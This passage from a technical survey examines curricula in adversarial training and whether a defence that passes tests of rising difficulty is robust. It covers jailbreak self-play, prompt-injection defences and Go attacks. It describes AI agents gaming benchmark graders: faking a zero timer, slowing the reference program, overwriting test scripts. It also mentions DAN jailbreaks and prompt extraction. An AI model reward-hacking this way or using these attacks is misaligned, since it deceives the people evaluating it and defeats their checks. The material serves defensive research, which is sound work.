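There are good reasons to doubt these results. The rounding levels are about 17/255 apart, so an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255 can still make most values round to either of two levels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, which leaves up to 2³⁰⁷² rounded images, far too many for training to cover. Rounding can also cause gradient masking, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cai and colleagues included attacks from a substitute network, which avoid this problem, but such attacks are usually weaker than a well-designed attack on the network itself.

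Later tests did not uphold the figures. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *SAT*, found that the scheme "suffers from gradient obfuscation", another name for masking. Partly for that reason, they left it out of their comparison and gave no accuracy for it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, retrained the curriculum on a large network and do not mention quantisation. On CIFAR-10, they measured 46.06% accuracy against 20-step PGD, almost the same as ordinary adversarial training. Against a version of PGD that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, they measured 42.28%, which was 4.5 points below ordinary adversarial training.

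Both groups were promoting rival methods, and neither published a score for the original quantised network under a stronger attack, so the size of the overestimate is unclear. But 69.27% would also have beaten the best of the seven classifiers that Angioni and colleagues compared six years later, which scored 63.30% under AutoPGD. Most of the claimed 23-point gain was very probably due to masking.

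### Schedules that depend on the image

A fixed number of steps can produce a strong attack on one image and a weak one on another. Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by how much an attack has left to gain. For an altered image x′, made from x, they compute

c(x′) = ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient at x′, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The formula gives the most that the loss could still rise within the budget if the gradient stayed constant. When the value is zero, the loss cannot rise any further by this estimate.

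For the two-pixel image, c is 0.60 after PGD(1), 0.20 after PGD(3), 0.24 after PGD(5) and 0.17 after PGD(7). Ranking the attacks by c correctly places PGD(5) as weaker than PGD(3), while ranking them by number of steps does not. c is zero at (0.60, 0.40), where the loss reaches its maximum of 1.80.

During training, PGD stops altering an image once c falls below a limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit started at 0.5 and decreased steadily to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs, so the attacks became more thorough. Wang, Ma and colleagues chose this schedule after finding that a network trained on FGSM for its first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout.

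*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces friendly adversarial training, which needs no preset schedule. It runs PGD on each image and checks the network's prediction after every step. Once the network misclassifies the image, PGD takes at most a few more steps, usually between zero and three. If the network never misclassifies it, PGD runs to its maximum number of steps. Training therefore uses images just past the point of failure instead of the worst ones available, which early in training can resemble ordinary members of another class to the network.

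The difficulty rises automatically as the network becomes more robust, because PGD needs more steps to fool it. The difficulty can also fall. If the network starts to fail after two steps on an image that used to need eight, PGD stops near the second step and training uses that easier image. The basic curriculum of Cai and colleagues never returns to weaker attacks in this way. But friendly training revisits only points along the path that its own version of PGD takes, so it does not guarantee robustness to other attacks.

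Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using large networks trained on CIFAR-10. They took the first three rows from Wang, Ma and colleagues. The last column uses PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum by number of steps | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Schedule based on c | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
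| Friendly, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With the same training budget as ordinary PGD training, friendly training mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images and barely changed robust accuracy. Robust accuracy improved only when Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, and in their other experiments doubling it made ordinary PGD training fail.

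A stronger test can reverse these small gains. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, the schedule based on c had a robust accuracy of 45.38%, compared with 49.72% for ordinary PGD training with early stopping. Their own curriculum, which stops PGD when the network's confidence in a wrong answer passes a rising limit, reached 50.75%. On a smaller network, however, their curriculum reached 44.54%, compared with 45.19% for ordinary training. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) warns that friendly training and similar methods may produce examples too closely fitted to PGD to protect against AutoAttack.

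Curricula helped more clearly when the full-strength attack was too hard to learn from. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.45, ordinary PGD training produced a network that gave the same output for every image and scored 11.22%. The schedule based on c reached 65.71% under AutoAttack. This is evidence that starting with easy attacks can make training possible, a more modest benefit than Cai and colleagues reported.

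### Curricula for language models

Recent work on language models trains an attacker and a defender together, so difficulty depends on the attacker's skill rather than a number of steps. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write a single message that gets a harmful answer. They can then train it to hold multi-turn conversations. Next, they pit a trained attacker against a defender, Qwen2.5-7B, and train the two models alternately.

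This curriculum is for the attacker. The defender skips the easy stage and faces a trained opponent from the beginning. Cai and colleagues did the reverse. Because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, the defender soon dominated when both models started untrained, and it then had little to learn from. Removing the curriculum raised the average attack success rate on all four public sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests in the evaluation. For example, the rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak difference could be chance, because results without the curriculum varied widely across the three training runs.

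The main evaluation tests the defender on these public sets, not on saved earlier versions of the attacker. One set contains old, fairly simple attacks known as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tell the model to play a character without rules. They still succeeded about 24% of the time against the defender trained with the stronger attacker, compared with 39.3% before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker had settled on a narrow range of tricks, so the defender saw too little variety.

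Other studies report progress against the current attacker. In *CoDeL* (2026), which trains defences against prompt injection, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. Each figure measures that round's attacker against that round's defender, so the fall does not show whether the first round's attacks still fail. In a separate run with fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 40.4% to zero, but the defender had trained on those attacks throughout. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) infers from higher overall robustness that its defender had learned to stop attacks that once beat it, but does not replay those attacks, which would have tested the claim directly.

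Some systems do keep the earlier stages in training. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) stores every successful jailbreak in a growing archive and fine-tunes each new defender on the archive together with harmless requests. This resembles batch mixing, except that the stored jailbreaks stay the same while batch mixing searches again. *DACE* (2026) also trains on a pool of old attacks, and it defines a measure of forgetting between an earlier time s and a later time t:

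F(s, t) = average over x in H of [ success rate of x at time t − success rate of x at time s ]

H is the set of attacks that succeeded at time s. The defender has forgotten if F exceeds a chosen tolerance.

This definition can miss the most important losses. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time in round 1, 5% after the patch in round 2, and 60% in round 5. F(1, 5) is −30 percentage points, which looks like an improvement, although the defender has lost 55 points of protection since round 2. As with negative flips, it is better to compare against the best earlier result. The set H should also include attacks that failed at time s, since the defender was already stopping them.

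*FORK* (2026) tests the earlier stages most directly, by running every saved attacker against every saved guardrail. Old attackers are worth keeping because, as *DARWIN* (2026) warns, continual training may make attackers, too, forget strategies that used to work. In *FORK*, updates alternate between the two sides, from guardrail D0 to attacker A1, guardrail D2 and so on up to D8. Averaged over all the attackers, the attack success rate within five attempts fell from 51.0% against D0 to 32.7% against D4.

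The next guardrail, D6, was weaker against an old attacker, A3, which had succeeded 31.2% of the time against D4. A3 was the strongest of all the attackers against D6, ahead of the later A7, which succeeded 39.1% of the time, so A3's success rate had risen by about eight points or more. With 65 test cases, that is only about five cases, and chance could account for some of them. But a developer who tested D6 only against A5, the newest attacker at that point, would have seen the success rate rise from 35.9% to 37.5%, a difference of one case.

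## Whether tests of increasing difficulty are valid evidence of robustness

A developer who follows a monotonic difficulty schedule learns that version 1 withstood attack 1, version 2 withstood the harder attack 2, and so on up to attack m. These results alone do not show that the final version withstands all m attacks, let alone others like them.

### Four passes, two failures

In this made-up example, a developer patches a defence three times, and each version withstands the attack that it was meant to stop.

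| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | withstands | fails | fails | fails |
| Version 2 | withstands | withstands | fails | fails |
| Version 3 | fails | withstands | withstands | fails |
| Version 4 | fails | withstands | fails | withstands |

The passes run down the diagonal, but version 4, the one the developer releases, fails against attacks 1 and 3. The developer cannot know this, because the schedule includes only seven of the sixteen tests: the four on the diagonal and the three immediately to the right of it, where each new attack first succeeded. Only one of the seven involves version 4, and the other three passes belong to versions the developer has since replaced. The same problem occurred when Dai and colleagues patched a CIFAR-10 network against four attacks in turn. Later patches removed almost all the robustness to StAdv that an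 earlier one had added.

Passing attack 4 guarantees passing the other three attacks only if attack 4 breaks every input that they break. It may not, because a strong attack can search badly, and attacks of different kinds usually break only some of the same inputs. If attack 3 breaks 50 of 1,000 inputs, attack 4 breaks 80, and they have 30 in common, a developer who runs only attack 4 misses 20 broken inputs.

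A patch can also change which attack is hardest. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, StAdv was the most damaging of the four attacks before the patch against it, the least damaging straight afterwards, and the most damaging again one patch later. Published rankings of attacks may therefore not hold for a newly patched model. *AttackBench* (2024), for example, ranks gradient-based attacks by their average performance over several robust models, which is useful for choosing an attack to try on an unfamiliar model.

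The passes also provide no information about attacks harder than attack m. Using one of their curricula, Cai and colleagues trained a network that withstood its training attacks on most images but withstood a wider set of attacks on almost none.

Attack success rates often fall from round to round, but this is evidence of robustness only if the rates can be meaningfully compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes, and under what conditions. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. In medicine, comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not show that the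 new treatment is better. A fall from 40% in round 1 to 10% in round 4 has the same problem, because both the attack and the defence have changed. The number of attempts also matters, since an attack that works on 10% of single attempts will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

### When the conclusion does follow

Write Sᵢ(V) for the set of test inputs on which attack i succeeds against version V. The schedule shows that Sᵢ(Vᵢ) is empty for every attack i. The developer wants to know that Sᵢ(Vₘ) is empty too, where Vₘ is the final version. Either of these conditions would be enough, with ⊆ meaning "is contained in":

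retention: Sᵢ(Vₘ) ⊆ Sᵢ(Vᵢ) for every i

nesting on the final version: Sᵢ(Vₘ) ⊆ Sₘ(Vₘ) for every i

Retention here means that no later patch lets an old attack succeed where it used to fail. Nesting means that the last attack breaks everything the earlier ones can still break. Version 4 in the table satisfies neither condition. It fails against attack 1, which version 1 withstood, so retention does not hold. Nesting does not hold either, because attack 1 succeeds where attack 4 fails.

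Nesting gives a stronger guarantee than retention alone when the developer lets each attack succeed on a few inputs. Suppose a version passes if each attack breaks at most 5% of the inputs. With nesting, all the attacks together break at most 5%. With retention alone, four attacks could each break a different 5%, so an attacker who can choose between them could break 20%.

Some designs satisfy retention automatically. If each patch adds a filter that can only block messages, and the developer never retrains or removes a filter, then every message that an earlier version blocked stays blocked, including harmless ones. For image classifiers, a mathematical proof that no change within the largest budget fools the classifier would cover every attack within that budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they exist, but point out that each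 one covers only the images checked and that most methods need a network designed for the purpose. Without a proof or a design of this kind, the developer can check either condition only by running the earlier attacks on the final version, which makes the schedule unnecessary as evidence.

### Do attacks form a single order?

Social scientists can test whether a set of questions runs from easy to hard using a method that Louis Guttman developed for questionnaires in the 1940s. In a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who gets a hard question right also gets all the easier ones right. For example, a pupil who can multiply can also subtract, and a pupil who can subtract can also add. You can therefore tell which questions someone got right from how many they got right. Four questions can produce 16 patterns of right and wrong answers, but only five fit the scale.

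To apply this to attacks, treat each test input as a pupil and each attack as a question, which the defence gets "right" if it withstands the attack on that input. Suppose that a developer runs three attacks on the final version, using the same 100 inputs:

| Attack A (weakest) | Attack B | Attack C (strongest) | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| withstands | withstands | withstands | 50 |
| withstands | withstands | fails | 25 |
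| withstands | fails | fails | 12 |
| fails | fails | fails | 5 |
| fails | withstands | withstands | 8 |

The eight inputs in the last row break the order, because only the weakest attack succeeds on them. Each has two passes, so the scale predicts a failure against C alone. The real failure is against A, which makes two wrong predictions per input and 16 in all. The usual summary is

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors / total results = 1 − 16/300 = 0.95

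*Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) gives 0.90 as the customary minimum, so these attacks would qualify as a scale. But a developer who ran only attack C would report a robust accuracy of 58%, when the union accuracy is 50%.

The coefficient is too high when most of the results are the same, as they are for a well-patched defence. If A breaks 4 inputs, B breaks 5 and C breaks 6, with no overlap, the coefficient is still 0.94, although running C alone would find only 6 of the 15 broken inputs.

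A stricter measure, the coefficient of scalability, compares the errors with the number expected by chance. One way to calculate it is to take the attacks in pairs and count an error whenever the weaker attack succeeds on an input and the stronger one does not. In the table, this happens 8 times for A and B, 8 times for A and C, and never for B and C. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, the expected total would be

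100 × (0.13 × 0.83 + 0.13 × 0.58 + 0.17 × 0.58) ≈ 28.2

so the coefficient is 1 − 16/28.2 = 0.43, below the customary minimum of 0.60. For the three attacks with no overlap, it is −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

Linacre is sceptical of both measures, partly because researchers define scalability in two ways that give very different values. For security, the list of eight inputs is more useful than either coefficient, since an attacker needs only one of those inputs. The coefficients could still help a developer decide whether an ordering is good enough to guide which attacks to run first.

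No published study seems to have applied Guttman scaling to attacks on AI systems. The closest work is *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which uses item response theory, a statistical method descended from Guttman's, to estimate the difficulty of benchmark questions from the results of 12 models. The estimates stayed stable when the researchers left out any one model. Difficulty estimates for attacks may be less stable, because a patch is meant to change the difficulty of a particular attack.

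Some indirect evidence suggests that jailbreaks don't have a single order of difficulty. If they did, then of any two defences, one would stop every attack that the other stopped, so one defence would be at least as good as all the rest against every attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two large comparisons, one of them with 19 attacks and 9 defences, that found no universally best defence. This evidence is weak because "best" in such comparisons can also depend on speed and on how many harmless requests a defence refuses.

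### What a schedule is good for

A failure, unlike a pass, is conclusive without any assumption about the order of attacks. If a version fails against a weak attack, the developer can reject it without paying for stronger ones. Suppose a weak attack costs $1 to run and a strong one $100, and half of all candidate patches fail against the weak attack. Running the weak attack first lowers the average cost per candidate from $100 to $51.

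Attacks that need little compute can also give early warning, because a developer can run them many times during training. This warning is unreliable, though, because accuracy against a weak attack can rise while robustness to a stronger one collapses, as Pan found.

Tests of increasing difficulty can measure how much effort an attacker needs. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the perturbation budget until the attack always succeeds. If the attacker has no fixed budget, they recommend reporting the typical size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. A patch that doubles this size makes the attacker's job harder, even if the attack still succeeds eventually.

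For language models, the capability of the attacking model can serve as the scale of difficulty. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The gap in capability predicted the success rate against a given target. This is the best available evidence for ordering attackers from weak to strong, but because it concerns averages, it doesn't show whether a stronger attacker finds every attack that a weaker one does.

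### Graders hardened against a weaker attacker

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a defence that withstands a weaker attacker also withstands stronger ones. The defences are graders, the programs that mark an AI agent's work on a benchmark. An attack earns full marks without doing the task. In KernelBench, for example, agents write programs for graphics chips and score points for speed. One exploit replaces the clock function with a version that always returns zero, so the program appears to take no time.

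The researchers' hacker-fixer loop uses three AI agents:

1. The hacker gets up to three tries at earning full marks by cheating. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. The fixer reads the successful exploit and edits the grader to block it.
3. The solver does the task honestly. If the edited grader rejects its work, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again.

The hacker and the fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. The loop could run for up to ten rounds, and fixers working on different tasks could share general repairs through a common store. Zhong and colleagues then attacked the final graders with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In some tests, the attacker also received a description of an exploit that others had published.

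| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a published exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% | – | – |
| Honest solutions accepted (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the grader that withstood the weaker attacker also withstood stronger ones. This result covers only one grader, which all the KernelBench tasks in the experiment share, and each model attacked it 49 times without hints. If those attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

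The shared grader helps explain why KernelBench went so much better than Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks. A repair found on one KernelBench task works for all of them, and the final grader contained code from 13 tasks. Terminal Bench tasks have separate tests, which run in the same container (an isolated computing environment) the agent has been working in. One published exploit leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear and overwrites it. The exploit's success rate fell only from 87% to 73%. Some tasks have flaws that no grader could fix. One requires the agent to erase a file securely, but from inside the container a securely erased file looks the same as one deleted in the ordinary way.

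The KernelBench grader also regressed between versions, although the final attack success rates were zero. The researchers stored the attackers' submissions and scored the same ones on several versions of the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints succeeded 2% of the time on the second version, 61% on the fifth, and never from the eighth onwards. With 49 submissions, the fifth version accepted at least 29 that the second had blocked. The 61% was measured after the researchers relaxed the fifth version's over-strict checks. Before that, it blocked all 49 attacks but also rejected every honest solution, so much of its apparent robustness came from checks that made it unusable. Claude Opus 4.7's attacks without hints succeeded 2% of the time on both the second version and the relaxed fifth, so a developer who tested with that model alone would have missed the regression.

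Repairs also caused a regression for honest users. On KernelBench, a fixed reference solution replaced the solver agent. This solution never used the standard method of loading custom code, so the loop did not detect when repairs blocked that method. In the eleventh iteration, a fixer found the problem on its own and narrowed the check, which raised the share of Gemini's honest solutions accepted from zero to 94%. The next two iterations copied the stricter check back from the common store, and the share returned to zero. The 98% in the table was measured after the researchers relaxed the graders again.

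### Who can read the source code

Gemini 3 Flash was a less capable attacker than the models that tested the final graders, but it could read the grader's source code during most of the loop and they could not. The experiment therefore compares attackers that differ in both capability and information, and Gemini 3 Flash's access to the code may make up for its lower capability.

Access to the source helped hackers find an exploit in how KernelBench calculates speed-up. KernelBench divides the reference program's running time by the submission's, so an agent can also score well by slowing down the reference program. After reading the source, the hacker found the reference program in memory and made it do useless work before every timed run, for a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers with the source used this exploit successfully twice. Hackers without the source did not find it in 49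 attempts.

When Zhong and colleagues removed both the source code and the common store, the KernelBench hacker stopped finding exploits by the second iteration. The grader had passed every test in its series, so it counted as robust under the loop's own rule. But the two stronger attackers could still exploit it. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 20% of the time, down from 76% before any hardening, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before.

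On Terminal Bench, taking away only the source code raised the published exploits' success rate from 42.9% against the original graders to 50.7%, not counting attempts that turned out to be honest solutions. The researchers suspect that the hacker never tried exploits of this type, so the fixer never blocked them, and that the fixer's repairs added more scripts for them to hijack.

The attacker's access to the grader also determines whether replaying stored attacks is a fair test. The test attackers in this experiment saw neither the grader nor its verdicts, so they would have submitted the same work to any version. The researchers could therefore score stored submissions instead of repeating the attacks. An attacker who can read the grader would adapt to each version, so the developer would have to search for new attacks each time.

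A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), did search again. It also used weaker models to harden graders, but let the stronger test attackers read the source. The table gives the success rates against the hardened graders.

| Test attacker | KernelBench, without source | KernelBench, with source | Terminal Bench, without source | Terminal Bench, with source |
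|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 62.9% | 7.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 81.1% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.2% |

Hardening also helped against attackers that had the grader's source code. Before hardening, Opus 5 succeeded more than 98% of the time on both benchmarks. But the near-zero rates on KernelBench depend on keeping the grader hidden, which will be difficult because both research groups have published their hardened graders or plan to.

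The same study contains a clear example of a patch that changes which attack is harder. Before the loop starts, the system moves the grader into a separate container that the agent can't touch. Against GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal Bench, this one change had very different effects on three attacks:

| GPT-5.6 Sol's information | Original grader | Separated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.5% | 19.9% |
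| Task and published exploits | 88.2% | 3.9% |
| Task and grader's source code | 82.4% | 89.9% |

With the original grader, attacks guided by published exploits succeeded most often, so a difficulty schedule would have ranked them as the hardest test. After the change, they succeeded least often, probably because they targeted weaknesses that no longer existed. A developer who kept only this attack would have measured an attack success rate of 3.9% for a grader that Sol could beat nine times out of ten after reading the source.

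Hardening in rounds still produced better graders than a single large repair. Zeng and colleagues gave one fixer up to 15 successful attacks, all collected against the separated grader, and let it make one repair. Opus 5, with access to the source, then succeeded in 83.3% of its attacks, or 72.5% if the fixer could skip the checks on honest solutions. After 15 rounds of attack and repair, it succeeded in 63.1%. In one task, the hacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the hacker overwrote it. Nobody could have collected the second exploit in advance, because its target did not exist until the first repair. Such rounds are a good way to find weaknesses, but evidence that the resulting grader is robust still has to come from tests of the final version.

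### Testing the version that will be released

The basic change is to fill in the bottom row of the version-by-attack table by running every earlier attack, including the weak ones, against the release candidate. With m attacks, this takes m tests, whereas rerunning all earlier attacks after every patch would take 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2. For 20 attacks, that is 20 tests instead of 210. If a test leads to another patch, the patched system is a new version and needs its own row.

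The developer should test the whole system as it will run when released. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that, across seven language models and three attacks, the same jailbreak could have very different success rates when only the target's operating conditions changed. A pass under laboratory settings may therefore not apply to the released product.

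Each attack should run both as a replay and as a new search. The new search should have the same number of attempts and the same access as before, and should also run against the previous release, so that the two success rates are comparable. A further run with more access, such as the defence's source code, would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy. Attacks should also be repeated enough times to detect those that succeed only occasionally. Zeng and colleagues report that, of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally cheat on without the source, 201 had no successful attacks in three tries after hardening. But an attack that works one time in five fails three times in a row about half the time, so some of those tasks are probably still vulnerable.

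Tests of legitimate use also need both old and new inputs. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored honest solutions but rejected a new one because it blocked a file that the new solution needed.

Finally, the developer should keep some attacks out of the patching process. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with attacks used in training, even supposedly the strongest ones, because the defence may have overfitted to them. The developer should hold back whole families of attacks rather than a few messages from each, since near-copies of the attacks used for patching would make the test too easy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, by training it on three attack families and testing it on a fourth, with each family left out in turn. AdvGuard caught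 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. That is good evidence about these four families, although such a high score may mean that they resemble one another, and an attacker who designs messages to evade AdvGuard could succeed more often.

A held-back attack stays informative only while it has no influence on the defence. If it succeeds and the developer patches against it, it joins the regression suite, and the next release needs a new held-back attack. Even without such a patch, a developer who tries ten versions and releases the one that does best against the held-back attack has partly fitted the defence to it. Keeping several attack families in reserve and using a fresh one for each release is safer.

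## New attacks on defences that block all the old ones

A regression suite contains only attacks that someone has already found. Passing it shows that those attacks remain blocked but very little about other attacks, because the developer has patched the defence against the known ones and the next attacker will look for something else. If the suite were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, 300 attacks with no successes would mean that the true success rate was very probably below about 1%, but the same result on a suite of known attacks doesn't support that estimate.

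In the clearest demonstration, researchers patched a Go-playing program nine times, checked it against every earlier attacker, and then trained new attackers against it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the research, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. This search is measured in visits, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

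*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time and loses all of it. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness by iterated adversarial training. Each round had two steps:

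1. Fine-tune KataGo, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the other 82% against itself. The games against itself preserve its general ability.
2. Fine-tune the attacker against a frozen copy of the new KataGo. The attacker can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights.

In round 1, the researchers trained KataGo version V1 against the original attacker, A0, then trained attacker A1 against V1. They continued in this way up to V9 and A9, then played every attacker against every version. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. V9 lost only a few per cent of its games against attackers from previous rounds, so it would have passed any regression suite that tolerated an occasional loss.

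New attackers did much better. A9 trained against V9, and no later version of KataGo trained against A9. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that never played V1 to V8, one starting from an early, weak version of the original attacker and the other from the finished version. The table shows the share of games each attacker won against V9. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor, and each attacker's total includes the training of the attacker it started from.

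| Attacker | Total training, GPU-days | V9 at 512 visits | V9 at 4,096 visits | V9 at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A9 | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from an early attacker | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| New, from the original attacker | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |

The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much compute as V9. It still won 13% of games with no search, so its wins did not come only from searching more than its opponent. Its success faded at 4,096 visits, but A9's did not, even though A9 had never trained against V9 at more than 512 visits.

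A new attacker's failure is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker had a serious chance of succeeding. In the earlier rounds, A5, A6 and A8 did poorly against the versions they had trained against. A developer who stopped after round 8 would have had a program that beat all the old attackers and mostly held off a new one. Yet A9 later beat V8 too, even when V8 searched deeply. A8 had trained for only 308 GPU-days in its own round, compared with 1,005 for A9, and may also have got stuck refining a poor strategy.

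### Why the old attacks stayed blocked

The image classifiers described earlier lost most of their robustness to old attacks when developers fine-tuned them only on the newest one. KataGo also played only the newest attacker in each round, but it stayed robust to the old attacks, probably because it trains on a sliding window of recent games. In this experiment, the window was large enough to hold all the games from every previous round of defence, so each patch also trained KataGo on the old attacks. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, though they think it probably helped.

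The attackers had smaller windows, and each round's games dropped out of them completely during the next round. The attackers still beat the older versions of KataGo. This is not very surprising, since V3, for example, had learned nothing that would help it against an attack invented in round 7.

KataGo rarely won every game against an attacker it had trained on, and it kept losing at very low visit counts. The patches also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against V9, although V9 was still clearly stronger than any human.

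### Why close variants still worked

A1 to A9 all used the same basic attack, but they differed in the size and position of the ring and in the size and shape of the group inside it. For example, A2 built a very large inner group, while A9 built a small diamond. These differences don't matter much to a human player, who can beat all nine by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured. KataGo had examples of the attack in every round, but it learned to handle the shapes it saw and not this general rule.

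One explanation for the cyclic attack's success was that KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A fine-tuned cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. On a small board, they also built a ring position that Black was winning, but the program estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

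So convolutional networks are not the whole cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. Nine rounds of training against one attacker at a time add only a few kinds of these. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's account for general readers, reports that KataGo became robust to all previous attackers, but that this robustness did not transfer to unseen ones.

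KataGo's developer had the same experience. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from hand-written cyclic positions, and the program soon defended well against the original attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained two attackers against the version from December 2023. One used a new ring shape, and the other exploited an unrelated weakness in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, and by May 2024 both had almost stopped working. The researchers then trained a third attacker, which built larger rings.

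| Attacker | KataGo's visits | Wins against December 2023 version | Wins against May 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ring shape | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Larger ring | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

The patch would have scored very well on a regression suite made from the first two attackers. The third attacker's higher win rate against the May version does not mean that the patch weakened KataGo, because that attacker was trained against that version and not the December one.

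### Language-model defences

Similar failures are common among defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed collection of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. The new tests repeatedly proposed messages, scored the defence's responses and used the scores to choose the next messages. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the changes, gradients, or more than 500 people in an online competition.

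Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on its original paper's benchmark, using the attack they expected to work best.

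MetaSecAlign is the closest case to a defence patched from a regression suite, because it was trained on examples of known kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues compare this with training image classifiers on weak attacks. They argue that training has produced real robustness only when it searches for new attacks as it goes, and then only to the kinds of attack it searches for. The Go results suggest that even this may not be enough. KataGo was trained against a new attacker in each round, but that attacker stayed frozen while KataGo learned. PGD training instead attacks the current network at every step.

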